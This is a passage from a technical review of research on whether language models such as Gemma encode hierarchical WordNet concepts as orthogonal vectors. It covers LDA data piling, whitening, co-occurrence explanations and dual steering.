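At the other extreme, as ρ approaches 0, all the tokens used for fitting get the same projection. Statisticians call this data piling. Ahn and Marron (2010), in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*, studied directions on which all the points in a class project to a single value. When the data have more dimensions than points, infinitely many such directions exist, and the maximal one puts the two classes furthest apart.

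We can construct the corresponding vector for a single concept. The differences among 50 token vectors span at most 49 of the 2,048 dimensions. If we take the average of the token vectors, m, and remove the part that lies in that span, the remaining vector v is orthogonal to every difference between two tokens. So all 50 tokens have the same inner product with v, |v|², whatever the words mean.

Relation (a) then holds exactly for any nested lists. The child's vector is the average of the child's tokens minus a combination of differences between them. That makes it a weighted average of the child's tokens, with weights that add up to 1, though some may be negative. Every one of those tokens is also on the parent's list and has an inner product of |v(parent)|² with the parent's vector. Therefore

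v(child)·v(parent) = |v(parent)|²

which is relation (a). The argument needs no randomness, no whitening and no meaning. It only needs lists short enough for the parent's tokens to pile.

In *Double data piling leads to perfect classification*, Chang, Ahn and Jung (2021) show how the direction of a two-class classifier depends on the multiple of the identity added to the covariance. As the multiple grows, the direction approaches the difference between the class averages, and as it shrinks to zero, the direction approaches the maximal piling direction. They describe piling as a possible sign of overfitting, because new data from the same classes don't land on the two values that the training data project to.

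How close Park and colleagues' vectors come to piling depends on ρ, which they don't report. For a short list, ρ has to be very near 1 to prevent piling. With 50 tokens, S has variance in only 49 dimensions, where it averages 42μ. The estimator then keeps only 18% of the part of m in those dimensions, relative to the rest, when ρ = 0.9, and 2% when ρ = 0.5.

### What LDA can hide

In the earlier example of an uneven family, the parent had 100 mammals and 100 other animals. The cosine was 0.10 between any two mammals and 0.03 for every other pair. Using averages, the cosine in (a) was 0.51 for mammals. Ledoit and Wolf's formula sets ρ to 1 for these 200 tokens, so LDA also gives 0.51.

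Now suppose the list has 50 nouns in four forms each, and forms of the same noun have a cosine of 0.5, as "dog" and "dogs" might. The formula assumes that tokens are independent draws, so the similarity between these forms counts as a reliable pattern in the covariance and lowers ρ to about 0.6. The table gives the resulting cosines in (a). The last two columns give rougher estimates for split estimation.

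| Estimator | Mammals, all tokens | Other animals, all tokens | Mammals, 70% samples | Other animals, 70% samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| LDA | 0.01 | −0.02 | about 0 | −0.1 |

The two parent vectors are similar, with a cosine of 0.91, and Park and colleagues rely on this kind of similarity when they use averages to explain their shuffled baseline. Yet the small difference between the vectors removes nearly all of the failure in (a). The gap between mammals and other animals is variation within the parent concept, which LDA is designed to avoid, so LDA finds a direction along which both groups score about the same.

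This is a reasonable way to look for the vector the theory describes, but once an estimator has searched for constant projection, relation (a) is hardly a separate prediction. Gemma's cosines near 0 are compatible with a large difference between the average for mammals and the average for other animals. Split estimation reduces the piling effect but does not remove it, because a direction that balances the sampled mammals against the sampled non-mammals also roughly balances the animals outside the sample.

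### The pseudo-inverse without shrinkage

Park and colleagues write their formula with a pseudo-inverse, which is defined even when a matrix has no inverse. Using the pseudo-inverse makes no difference after shrinkage, because C is then invertible, but the result would be very different without shrinkage.

The pseudo-inverse of S discards every dimension in which S is zero. The tokens all have the same value in those dimensions, which contain the whole piling vector. Only the part of m inside the 49 dimensions where the tokens differ remains. For 50 random tokens, this is about 2.4% of m's squared length. The tokens would average about 1 along the resulting direction, with a standard deviation of about 6, so the estimator would have found a direction along which the tokens mostly differ.

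Without the shrinkage step, relation (a) would also fail for nested lists of random tokens. If the parent's list is twice as long as the child's and both are much shorter than 2,048, the cosine should be about −0.5. Someone who skipped this step could easily conclude that nesting does not produce right angles.

The result also depends on which covariance matrix one inverts. For two classes, *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) gives the maximal piling direction using a pseudo-inverse of the *global* covariance, computed around the mean of all the data. Fisher's original discriminant uses the covariance within each class. The two methods agree in low dimensions, but in high dimensions only the global version retains the piling component. For a single concept, the equivalent of using the global covariance is to compute the matrix without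 subtracting the tokens' mean.

### Averages balance out by construction

Averages avoid data piling, but they have a different automatic property. Suppose that the children of a concept divide its tokens among themselves without overlap. Write pᵢ for the share of the parent's tokens that belong to child i, cᵢ for that child's average, and v for the parent's average. Since v = Σ pᵢcᵢ,

Σ pᵢ (cᵢ − v)·v = (Σ pᵢcᵢ)·v − v·v = v·v − v·v = 0

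So the average of the inner products in relation (a), weighted by the children's sizes, is always exactly 0, whether the vectors are Gemma's (whitened or not), shuffled or random.

With two children, the parent's average lies on the line between the children's averages, so the two cosines are exact opposites whatever the sizes, like the 0.41 and −0.41 in the table. An average cosine near 0 over many families is therefore poor evidence for (a). Only the spread among siblings is informative, because a family with cosines of 0.41 and −0.41 has the same average as one with 0.02 and −0.02.

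The children in a WordNet family don't divide the parent's words exactly. Some words, such as "beast", may belong to the parent but to none of the children in the data, and some children fall below the 50-word minimum. If we treat these leftover words as one more child, the average over all the children is still 0, so the other children can average above or below 0 only as far as the leftovers offset them. The identity fails when words belong to two children, as "dog" does. It also fails under split estimation, because the children's samples no longer add up to the parent's.

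The same reasoning applies to the average cosine of about 0 that Shang and colleagues found in hidden layers. If each parent's vector was an average over the same members as its children's vectors, we would expect a value near 0.

Park and colleagues estimated average vectors for the WordNet nouns, but used them only to measure how individual words project. With averages, both the training words and the held-out words scattered more widely around their mean than with LDA, so Park and colleagues chose LDA. The result for held-out words favours LDA, since data piling affects only the words used for fitting. It suggests that words for one concept vary little along some shared dimensions, and that LDA finds these dimensions. Park and colleagues don't report the cosines in (a) for averages, so we can't tell how much of the flat line near 0 depends on LDA.

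### With and without whitening

The right angles disappeared when Park and colleagues centred Gemma's unembedding vectors without whitening them. They used all the tokens of each concept both with and without whitening.

This result limits the argument from data piling. Complete piling would produce right angles in any coordinates, so it cannot have occurred for the unwhitened vectors. A likely reason is that a few directions have much larger variance than the rest. They raise the average variance μ, and shrinkage then outweighs the small variances in the many dimensions where the tokens could have piled.

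One can read the comparison as showing that whitening reveals a hierarchy that is already there. The theory predicts right angles only under a causal inner product, so their absence in the original coordinates is not surprising. The whitening formula also doesn't use a list of concepts.

The other reading is that whitening *creates* the right angles. Consider nested lists of random tokens, with averages as concept vectors. The cosine in (a) averages 0 in any coordinates, but its typical size is 1/√k, where k is an effective number of dimensions:

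k = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

The sums run over directions in which the tokens are uncorrelated. Whitening makes all the variances equal, which raises k to its maximum of 2,048 and lowers the typical cosine to its minimum of 0.022. If half the total variance were in ten directions, k would be about 40 and the typical cosine 0.16. So even lists of random words would look less orthogonal without whitening.

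Word frequency can also move the cosine for real words away from 0. Suppose the original vectors have one dominant coordinate that reflects how common a word is. Let the parent's average be 1 standard deviation above the vocabulary mean on this coordinate and the child's 1.5, because the child's words are more common. In the remaining coordinates, let the parent's vector and the step to the child be orthogonal, with a squared length of 100 each. If the dominant coordinate has a standard deviation of 15, the cosine in (a) is 0.50 before whitening and 0.005 afterwards. The difference in frequency is still there after whitening, but it barely affects the cosine. Whether that reveals a hierarchy or hides a real difference between parent and child depends on which inner product one considers meaningful.

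Without whitening, Park and colleagues compare only the original vectors. A shuffled baseline would help explain why orthogonality fails there. If the values for shuffled vectors scattered as widely as those for the original vectors, the failure would mostly reflect the small effective number of dimensions. If they stayed much closer to 0, whitening would be suppressing something specific to the real words.

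Other studies don't settle the question. Marinov and colleagues, who used averaged differences between translated words instead of LDA, found that the causal inner product reduced the overlap between language directions in three models, which fits both readings. Nava and Wyart say their conclusions about Gemma hold with and without whitening. But their main test concerns how the branches of a hierarchy separate, and in their main text they give parent-child cosines only for whitened vectors.

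### Counting tokens equally or by frequency

Whitening also depends on how much weight each token gets. Park and colleagues' formula gives a fragment that almost never occurs in text the same weight as "the". Weighting each token by its frequency in text instead would better reflect what the model usually has to predict.

If words were weighted by how often they occur, the idealised proof of relation (a) would still work, with a concept's share of running text replacing its share of the vocabulary. Concept vectors would become weighted averages, so "dog" would contribute far more to the animal vector than "aardvark".

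Frequency-weighted whitening could change the geometry a great deal. If a token makes up a fraction f of the text, its squared length after this whitening can't exceed 1/f. A token that makes up 5% of the text would have a squared length of at most 20, compared with a frequency-weighted average of 2,048. Every token that makes up more than about 0.05% of the text would have a squared length below that average.

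Chance cosines would become larger if one kept averaging the words on each list equally. For lists drawn evenly from the vocabulary, any unequal weighting gives a lower k than equal weighting. Neither Park and colleagues nor Nava and Wyart report a frequency-weighted version.

### Which words and which parent

The 50-word minimum affects (a) because short lists pile more easily, and because a child with a small share of its parent's tokens gives a cosine near 0 even if its words score unusually high or low. A lower minimum would therefore add concepts that look orthogonal almost regardless of their meaning, while a higher one would give a harder test on fewer concepts. Fitting on 70% samples leaves only 35 tokens for the smallest concepts.

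Inflected forms also push (a) towards 0. Besides making arbitrary lists of nouns replicate better across samples, they can lower the shrinkage weight, as in the uneven family. Using one form per noun, or keeping all forms of a noun in the same sample, remedies both effects.

Words with several senses usually push (a) away from 0, but only if their share differs between the child and the parent. Suppose 10% of the tokens on an animal list mostly mean something else, as "seal" and "crane" might, and score about 0 on the animal vector. If the share among mammals were also 10%, mammals would score the same on average as animals overall. If it were 20%, they would score 11% lower, and for a child with a fifth of the parent's tokens, the cosine would be only about −0.06. So ambiguous words alone are unlikely to cause a large failure of orthogonality.

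Choosing a broader parent also reduces the child's share of the parent's tokens and makes condition (a) easier to satisfy. Nava and Wyart's rule places each concept as deep in the hierarchy as possible, so it should usually favour narrower parents and make the test stricter.

| Choice | Park and colleagues | Nava and Wyart |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator | LDA; averages only for word projections | follow Park and colleagues |
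| Shrinkage weight | Ledoit and Wolf's formula; not varied | not varied |
| Inner product | whitened, and centred only | whitened in the main test of (a) |
| Weighting of tokens in whitening | equal | equal |
| Tokens used for fitting | all, and separate 70% samples | separate 70% samples |
| Minimum list length | 50 words; not varied | not varied |
| Word forms | plurals, tenses and capitals | dictionary forms |
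| Words with several senses | included | left out |
| Parent | one, with no stated rule | the one that gives the greatest depth |

Nava and Wyart changed the word forms, the ambiguous words and the choice of parent together, so their cosines near 0 don't show how much each change contributed, and opposite effects could have cancelled. Neither study reports the cosines in (a) for average vectors computed from the same lists and samples. That comparison would need no new data and would show directly how much the right angles depend on LDA.

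## Explanations from word statistics and layer width

Park and colleagues derive the geometry that concept vectors must have if adding them to a context is to have no side effects. Their derivation doesn't explain why training would produce such vectors. Nava and Wyart propose an explanation based on word statistics, which involves neither steering nor a language model. Words close together in WordNet also tend to appear close together in text, and vectors that reflect this will separate plants from animals first, then birds from fish.

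### From word counts to vectors

Nava and Wyart counted pairs of words in the English Wikipedia of November 2023. They kept only words that WordNet lists as nouns, and counted two of them as a pair if they were at most 16 such words apart, with more weight for nearer pairs. If P(i, j) is the share of pairs that consist of words i and j, and P(i) is the overall share of word i, their measure of co-occurrence is

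M(i, j) = 2 [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

This measure is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they appear together three times that often. It can't go above 2 or below −2.

The theory assumes that M depends only on the number of WordNet links between two words. Individual pairs vary, but the average falls roughly exponentially with distance d. The fitted curve is

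f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

so each extra link multiplies M by 0.29. Words one link apart have an M of 0.57, which corresponds to appearing together 1.8 times as often as chance predicts. At two links the factor is about 1.2, and at four links it is 1.01. Nearby words also tend to share a more specific common ancestor, which might have explained the decline. But M still fell with distance when Nava and Wyart compared only pairs whose closest common ancestor was equally deep in the tree.

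Word2vec, an algorithm from 2013, learns a vector for each word from the words around it. Under simplifying assumptions, the inner products of these vectors approximate M, so the curve determines the angles between word vectors. In their tests, Nava and Wyart calculated such vectors directly from M instead of running word2vec.

### Why broad branches separate first

One example tree has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". For these seven words, the fitted curve gives a 7 × 7 matrix of M values. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of scores, one per word. If we replace each word's score with a weighted sum of all the scores, using the M values in that word's row as weights, every score is multiplied by the same number, the eigenvalue.

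For example, suppose "flower" starts with a score of 1, "tree" with −1 and all other words with 0. "Plant" is one link from both, so its new score is 0.57 − 0.57 = 0. The scores of "organism", "animal", "bird" and "fish" also cancel to 0. "Flower" gets 1.97 from itself and −0.17 from "tree", which makes 1.80, and "tree" gets −1.80. Every score has been multiplied by 1.80, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80.

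The four patterns with the largest eigenvalues are:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue | organism | plant | animal | flower, tree | bird, fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared by all | 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 each | 0.28 each |
| plants against animals | 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 each | −0.39 each |
| flower against tree | 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0 |
| bird against fish | 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |

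The other three patterns, with eigenvalues of 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06, contrast words at different levels of the tree.

The contrast between plants and animals has a larger eigenvalue than the contrast between flower and tree because more words support it. "Plant", "flower" and "tree" all have positive scores and are close to one another, so they raise each other's scores. In the narrower contrast, no other word raises the score of "flower", and its nearest relative with a nonzero score lowers it.

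A word's coordinate along each eigenvector is its score times the square root of the eigenvalue, so patterns with large eigenvalues contribute most to the differences between word vectors. Nava and Wyart prove that, for any full binary tree and any positive, decreasing curve, the strongest contrast at a higher branching point has an eigenvalue at least as large as the strongest one lower down. They extend this ordering to trees with more than two children per node, if the number is the same throughout. WordNet is irregular, so the result applies to it only approximately.

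### Tests on WordNet subtrees

The theory predicts an order of contrasts that does not appear in Park and colleagues' derivation. To test it, Nava and Wyart matched 11,735 WordNet concepts to single words in Gemma's vocabulary. They then sampled up to 5,000 binary subtrees for each of 21 possible roots. Each subtree has three levels below the root and contains 15 words.

For each subtree, they computed one matrix from the fitted curve and another from the actual vectors, either the Wikipedia vectors or Gemma-2B's whitened unembedding vectors. They took the k leading eigenvectors of each matrix and measured how much the two k-dimensional spaces overlap. Identical spaces score 1, and a random space would score k/15 on average. Comparing whole spaces is necessary because the "flower against tree" and "bird against fish" eigenvectors have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of the two fits the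 theory equally well.

Both sets of vectors scored well above a baseline that shuffled vectors across the whole vocabulary. That baseline replaces 15 related words with 15 unrelated ones, so it would score lower even if the model had only learned that the words share a topic. The real scores were also higher than a stricter baseline that kept the same 15 vectors and shuffled their positions within the subtree, which is evidence that the words are arranged as the theory predicts. With smaller subtrees of seven words, which allowed 144 roots, the scores were still above the stricter baseline for most roots. A power-law curve also worked in place of the exponential formula, so the result didn't depend on that formula.

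The thousands of subtrees are not independent, because subtrees from the same root share many words. The evidence comes from 21 roots, or 144 for the smaller trees.

Gemma's vectors also passed when Nava and Wyart centred them without whitening. This check matters because whitening equalises the variance in all directions over the whole vocabulary, and the theory is about which directions have more variance. The predicted order can remain after whitening because the 15 words in a subtree still vary more in some directions than in others. In the middle layers of Gemma and of Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta, the scores were much lower but still exceeded the baselines.

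### The parent-child cosine without a language model

Nava and Wyart next asked whether word statistics would also produce relation (a). They built artificial vectors from the fitted curve, so that the inner product of two words' vectors depended only on the words' distance in WordNet. They kept the 2,048 leading dimensions to match Gemma. They then followed Park and colleagues' procedure, drawing separate 70% samples for each concept and estimating its vector with the same variant of LDA.

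The cosines between parents and child-minus-parent vectors clustered near 0, as they did for Gemma, but varied more. The main comparison used randomly chosen parents, which would give cosines away from 0 for any set of vectors. The more useful comparison is in an appendix, where shuffled vectors also gave cosines away from 0. Nava and Wyart plot these results but don't report numerical cosines.

Small deviations from 0 mean different things under the two theories. Park and colleagues treat exact orthogonality as the ideal, so under their theory a cosine of −0.04 is noise or an imperfect realisation. Nava and Wyart's artificial vectors give cosines that aren't exactly 0 even though their co-occurrence values contain no noise, so some deviation is expected under their theory. However, their 70% samples also add random variation, and the plots don't show how much of the deviation comes from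 the curve.

We can isolate the curve's contribution in the seven-word tree by using complete lists and simple averages, a calculation that Nava and Wyart don't report. If the animal concept consists of "animal", "bird" and "fish", its vector has an inner product of 0.90 with "bird" and a squared length of 0.95, which gives a cosine of −0.04 in relation (a). For the animal concept under the organism concept, the cosine is −0.02. These cosines differ from zero because the lists include the category names. "Animal" is one link from both "bird" and "fish", which are two links from each other, so "animal" scores above the list's average and the other two score slightly below it.

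If we remove the category names from the lists, both cosines become exactly 0, whatever the shape of the curve. They are also exactly 0 if we keep the names but give all pairs of different words the same M. So with complete lists, the right angle comes from the nesting of the lists and the symmetry of the tree, not from the decline in co-occurrence, which in this example moves the cosine slightly away from 0.

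Word statistics matter more with 70% samples. If the parent has 100 words, twice as many as the child, shuffled vectors would give a cosine of −0.24. If pairs of words on the list have an average M of 0.05, the value the curve gives for three links, the expected cosine is −0.14. With 1,000 words on the parent's list, it is −0.05. Because the words share this similarity, their averages replicate across samples, which is what the split test mainly measures. But this only requires words on a list to appear together more often than chance predicts, and doesn't depend on the coarse-to-fine order of the eigenvectors.

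### Whether hierarchy needs its own mechanism

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry in Gemma need not come from a mechanism specific to hierarchy. Vectors with no role in predicting the next token can reproduce both the order of contrasts and the near-right angles, so finding these patterns in Gemma is not evidence of such a mechanism.

They also make a stronger claim, that the organisation may be useful for function but "is not driven by it". The experiments don't establish this, because a mechanism sufficient to produce the geometry isn't necessarily the one that produced it in Gemma. Finding out would require training models on text with altered co-occurrence patterns and checking whether the geometry changed accordingly.

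The explanation also has two gaps. The artificial vectors used to test relation (a) take their distances from WordNet, so they already contain the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart compared the Wikipedia vectors with the predicted eigenvectors, but they don't report relation (a) for those vectors. That result would show whether actual, irregular word counts also give right angles.

The other gap is between word2vec and a language model. Gemma's unembedding vectors depend on which contexts make a word likely to come next. Words that fit the same contexts often appear near each other, but two spellings of one word, such as "gray" and "grey", fit the same contexts and rarely appear together. Nava and Wyart acknowledge that extending the theory to the training of transformers such as Gemma remains an open problem.

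The statistical theory mostly complements Park and colleagues' derivation. The derivation proposes a geometry that would be useful for steering, but it doesn't propose a mechanism for hierarchy either. Word statistics could explain why a model learns something close to that geometry.

The two accounts differ on siblings. Exact constant projection would make them orthogonal in whitened coordinates, while the fitted curve gives them a positive cosine because words two or three links apart still appear together more often than they would by chance. In the seven-word tree, this cosine is 0.08 for "bird" and "fish" and 0.05 for the plant and animal concepts. Gemma's sibling vectors also have positive cosines, so the statistical account fits the measurements better for siblings.

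### Why unrelated concepts become nearly orthogonal

Jiang and colleagues had already studied in 2024 how training could make unrelated concepts orthogonal. Their argument compares the odds of two words in different contexts. Suppose one context calls for a word for a ruler, and a second calls for the same but also makes clear that the word is English. If gender and language are unrelated, the odds of "king" against "queen" are the same in both contexts. The difference between the two context vectors therefore has an inner product of 0 with the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen".

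A right angle between two *token* differences also requires each concept's context and token directions to align, and Jiang and colleagues argue that training by gradient descent tends to align them. A context that calls for a female ruler should give "king" a probability of 0, but softmax only approaches 0 as the gap between logits grows without limit. Training therefore keeps increasing the inner product of the token difference u and the matching context difference v. In the simplified problem they analyse, each step adds a small multiple of v to u and the same multiple of u to v. If the multiple is 0.1, u + v grows by 10% and u − v shrinks by 10%, so over many steps u and v come to point the same way.

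In the simulations, even concepts that depended on each other were nearly orthogonal when the model had enough dimensions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the near-zero probabilities make the difference vectors for each concept long, while one concept usually changes the odds of another only moderately. If both vectors have length 10 and the second concept multiplies the odds of the first by 7.4, their inner product is 2 and their cosine is 0.02. The pattern was similar for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, where token differences were partly aligned within a concept and almost orthogonal between concepts.

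This argument explains near-orthogonality in general but not relation (a), which fails when the parent and child vectors are nearly orthogonal. It also concerns the model's original coordinates, where Gemma's parent-child right angles disappeared.

The statistical theory gives a simpler explanation for near-orthogonality. Words far apart in WordNet appear together about as often as they would by chance, so the inner products of their vectors are close to 0. For words four links apart, the fitted curve gives a cosine of 0.007.

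### Overlap and layer width

Another explanation, suggested by the critics' argument about random vectors, is that unrelated concepts are nearly orthogonal because the model has so many dimensions. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence on this in *Everyone Was Right* (2026), although they studied words and grammatical classes instead of parent and child concepts.

They looked at words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, and averaged a model's hidden vectors for each use. The *item effect* is what "walk" has in common across both uses, relative to the average word. The *class effect* is what all the verbs have in common, relative to the nouns. Whatever remains is an *interaction*, specific to "walk" as a verb. To measure how close the item and class effects are to orthogonal, they calculated the share of the item effects' squared length that lies along the class direction.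 Random vectors would give a share of about 1/d for a single class direction in a layer with d dimensions.

Houghton and colleagues first trained small networks, with one hidden layer of 8 to 256 units, on artificial languages with 60 word forms and four classes. In networks with ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs, each doubling of the width reduced the overlap *relative to chance* by about a third. The overlap was above chance in narrow layers and below it in wide ones, so in these networks a lack of room did force the effects onto shared directions. In purely linear networks, the overlap was below chance at every width, and changing the width did not affect it relative to chance.

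Six pretrained language models behaved differently. Three are from a family trained on a small corpus of language available to children (BabyLM), and three are from the Pythia family. The table gives the overlap between item and class effects for nouns and verbs at the final layer.

| Model | Width | Overlap | Chance | Overlap relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 768 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 4.2 |
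| BabyLM 350M | 1,024 | 0.0056 | 0.0010 | 5.9 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 2,048 | 0.0035 | 0.0005 | 7.6 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 0.0058 | 0.0013 | 4.6 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 0.0067 | 0.0010 | 6.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 0.0055 | 0.0005 | 11.3 |

An overlap of 0.0055 corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.07, so the effects are close to orthogonal, but random vectors of the same width would have a typical cosine of 0.02. In the Pythia models, the overlap stays nearly the same as width increases while the chance level falls by more than half, so the ratio of overlap to chance rises. If the effects were nearly orthogonal only because random directions in a large space are, this ratio would stay near 1. The remaining similarity between a word and its class therefore seems to reflect something the models learned, although models of different sizes also differ in more than width.

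The choice of coordinates affects the results here, as it does for Gemma. Houghton and colleagues divided each hidden dimension by its standard deviation, because a few dimensions have much larger values than the rest. Without this step, the overlap rose from 0.0055 to 0.0234 in the largest Pythia model but barely changed in the largest BabyLM model.

Between 7% and 24% of the interaction's squared length lay in the space spanned by the item and class effects, several times the chance level, so the interaction was not close to orthogonal to them. It also carried information about the class. After Houghton and colleagues removed the shared class direction from Pythia 1.4B, a simple classifier could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses 94% of the time. One direction therefore doesn't capture everything the model represents about being a verb, just as one vector with constant projection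 doesn't fully describe Gemma's representations of animals.

Some departures from an exact geometry may come from the network itself rather than from word statistics. When an artificial language had no interaction, the ReLU networks still showed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected from false positives alone.

These findings apply most directly to concepts that can vary independently, since each word in the study occurs in every class. Parent and child concepts can't vary independently, but the chance scatter of their cosines still depends on width. At 8,192 dimensions, it would be half as large as at Gemma's 2,048. Measuring the WordNet cosines in models of several widths would therefore help to separate the explanations. If the scatter shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the width, chance is enough to explain it. If it levels off in wider models,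 as the overlap does in Pythia, the remainder probably comes from how the words are used.

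## Interventions, internal layers and methods that assume the orthogonality

The WordNet cosines come from a fixed matrix of token vectors. Steering experiments and measurements in hidden layers could show whether a model's predictions depend on the same geometry. Several interpretability methods already assume that they do.

### The logit-shift table

In the one intervention they report, Park and colleagues scaled the contrast between two parents, such as animal minus plant, to length 1 and added it to context embeddings. They then calculated the change in log odds for two sets of token pairs, every plant with every animal and every mammal with every reptile. Under Definition 3, adding the vector should raise the odds of animals over plants without changing the odds between any mammal and any reptile. The table gives the mean change and its standard deviation over all pairs.

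| Vector added | Change for its own pairs | Contrast between two children | Change for the children's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal against a plant by about 168, while a change of −0.06 lowers the odds of a reptile against a mammal by 6%.

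However, the experiment doesn't require any text, because the shift in log odds is an inner product that doesn't depend on the context, as Park and colleagues note beside their table. Every number in the table is therefore an average of inner products between a concept vector and token vectors. The table would look the same if all the layers before the last one were random.

The means measure the same thing as relation (c), in which a contrast of parents is orthogonal to a contrast of children. The mammal-reptile change, averaged over all pairs, is the inner product of the plant-to-animal vector and the difference vector (average reptile minus average mammal). Unrelated vectors would also nearly satisfy (c), and the table has no unrelated contrast for comparison.

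The standard deviations are more informative, because Definition 3 requires zero change for *every* pair. Whitened tokens have a variance of 1 in every direction, so the standard deviation for random pairs of tokens from the whole vocabulary would be √2, or about 1.41. For mammals and reptiles it is 1.22, so these words are hardly closer together along the plant-to-animal direction than arbitrary words. A change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds between a mammal and a reptile by 3.4.

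The typical side effect is 24% as large as the intended effect for plants and animals, 16% for fluids and solids, and 8% for scientists and contestants. Steering with these vectors is therefore fairly selective, though less so than the theory requires.

Park and colleagues don't mention holding out any tokens for this test, and fitting alone would produce part of the parents' changes. If we used averages as concept vectors, two nonsense lists of N tokens each would produce a change of about √(2 × 2,048/N). This comes to 9.1 for lists of 50 tokens, the minimum in the WordNet experiments, and 5.1 for lists of 156. The 14.42 is well above what nonsense lists could produce. The plant and animal lists are probably much longer than 156 tokens, so fitting probably doesn't explain most of the 5.13 either, but the table doesn't include the lengths. The table also covers only three families out of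 593 noun concepts.

### From odds to probabilities

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), who include three of the hierarchy paper's four authors, reconsider how to judge such interventions. They point out that "logit differences are not probabilities". The odds between two words can stay constant while both probabilities change a great deal.

Suppose a context gives animals a total probability of 10%, plants 10% and all other tokens 80%. An exact plant-to-animal vector might raise every animal's logit by 2.56 and lower every plant's by 2.56. Animals would then rise to 62% and plants fall to 0.4%, but the other tokens would drop from 80% to 38%. None of the odds that must stay constant under Definition 3 would change. Replacing only plants with animals would instead put animals at 20% and leave the other tokens at 80%.

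The 2026 paper therefore measures the distance between two context embeddings by how much their predictions differ. Its measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as one distribution becomes a worse prediction of samples from the other. This gives every context embedding λ a second set of coordinates, the average of the unembedding vectors weighted by the probabilities that the model assigns:

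φ(λ) = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y)

Straight lines in the λ coordinates have a different meaning from straight lines in the φ coordinates, and a single flat geometry can't represent both kinds as straight. Park and colleagues illustrate the difference with MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches texts to images, and the texts "a black dog" and "a white dog". Halfway between the two embeddings in the λ coordinates, the most likely images include a black-and-white dog. Halfway between them in the φ coordinates, the prediction is an equal mixture of the predictions for the two texts.

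### What the new geometry implies for whitening

For small steps, the two sets of coordinates are related by

Δφ ≈ Cov[γ | λ] Δλ

where Cov[γ | λ] is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with each token weighted by its predicted probability. Whitening uses the same kind of matrix, but gives every token equal weight. The two matrices are equal only if the model considers all 256,000 tokens equally likely, as it would for a context embedding of zero. The causal inner product, as estimated by whitening, is therefore the new geometry at a single point, and one that real text is unlikely to come near.

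The paper doesn't work out what this means for parent and child concepts, but the earlier four-token vocabulary can show it. Let "dog" be (2, 0), "sparrow" (0, 2), and "table" and "river" (0, 0). The animal vector is (1, 1), and mammal minus animal is (1, −1). If all four tokens are equally likely, these vectors are orthogonal under the inverse covariance. In a context that gives "dog" 60%, "sparrow" 20% and the other two 10% each, their cosine under the same formula is −0.25.

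We can restore the right angle by recomputing the concept vectors as averages weighted by these probabilities. Before centring, the animal vector is then (1.5, 0.5) and the mammal vector is (2, 0), and relation (a) holds exactly. But each context now has its own animal vector, and the right angle again comes from averaging over nested lists. The fixed vectors that Park and colleagues estimated in 2024 would generally not stay orthogonal when the context changes.

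### Dual steering

A linear probe is a vector whose inner product with a context embedding predicts whether a concept is present. A common way to steer a model is to train such a probe and add it to the embedding. Park and colleagues call this Euclidean steering and consider it a type mismatch, because a probe acts on context embeddings and so belongs with the unembedding vectors. They propose dual steering, which adds the probe β to φ(λ) and then finds the context embedding that corresponds to the result.

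They prove that, of all the context embeddings with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the original ones. If the predictions also separate cleanly into the target concept and everything else, dual steering changes everything else as little as possible. For instance, steering from male to female after "He is my" should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone.

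In practice, the method takes many small steps and recomputes the covariance at each one. Each step solves

(Cov[γ | λ] + αI) Δλ = εβ

where ε sets the size of the step. The small term αI is necessary because a confident prediction involves only a few tokens. If the model considers only "father" and "uncle" likely, the covariance has almost no variation between male and female words, and without the extra term the equation may have no solution.

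Park and colleagues compared dual steering with Euclidean steering on Gemma-3-4B, using contrasts such as English to French and base verbs to third-person verbs, and on images with MetaCLIP-2. Both methods reached the target concept. To measure side effects, they recorded the total probability of the word pairs that express the concept, the KL divergence of the remaining distribution and changes in the ranking of unrelated outputs. Dual steering did better on all three measures. For one sentence that ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while Euclidean steering shifted much of it to the word "to" along the way.

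The advantage was smaller for some probes. Euclidean steering often preserved the rest of the distribution fairly well when the probe was the average difference between context embeddings with and without the concept. Such a probe is in the same space as the embedding, so the mismatch of types doesn't arise. Euclidean steering with this probe could still change the ranking of unrelated outputs.

These results concern contrasts between alternatives rather than parents and children. They also don't show how the 2024 concept vectors would perform, because Euclidean steering, the baseline in these experiments, adds the probe without first converting it by the causal inner product. They do suggest a better version of the logit-shift test, which would add the plant-to-animal vector in real contexts and record the probabilities of words for mammals, words for reptiles and unrelated words. Unlike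 the logit shifts, these probabilities would depend on the context.

### Recovering parents in hidden layers

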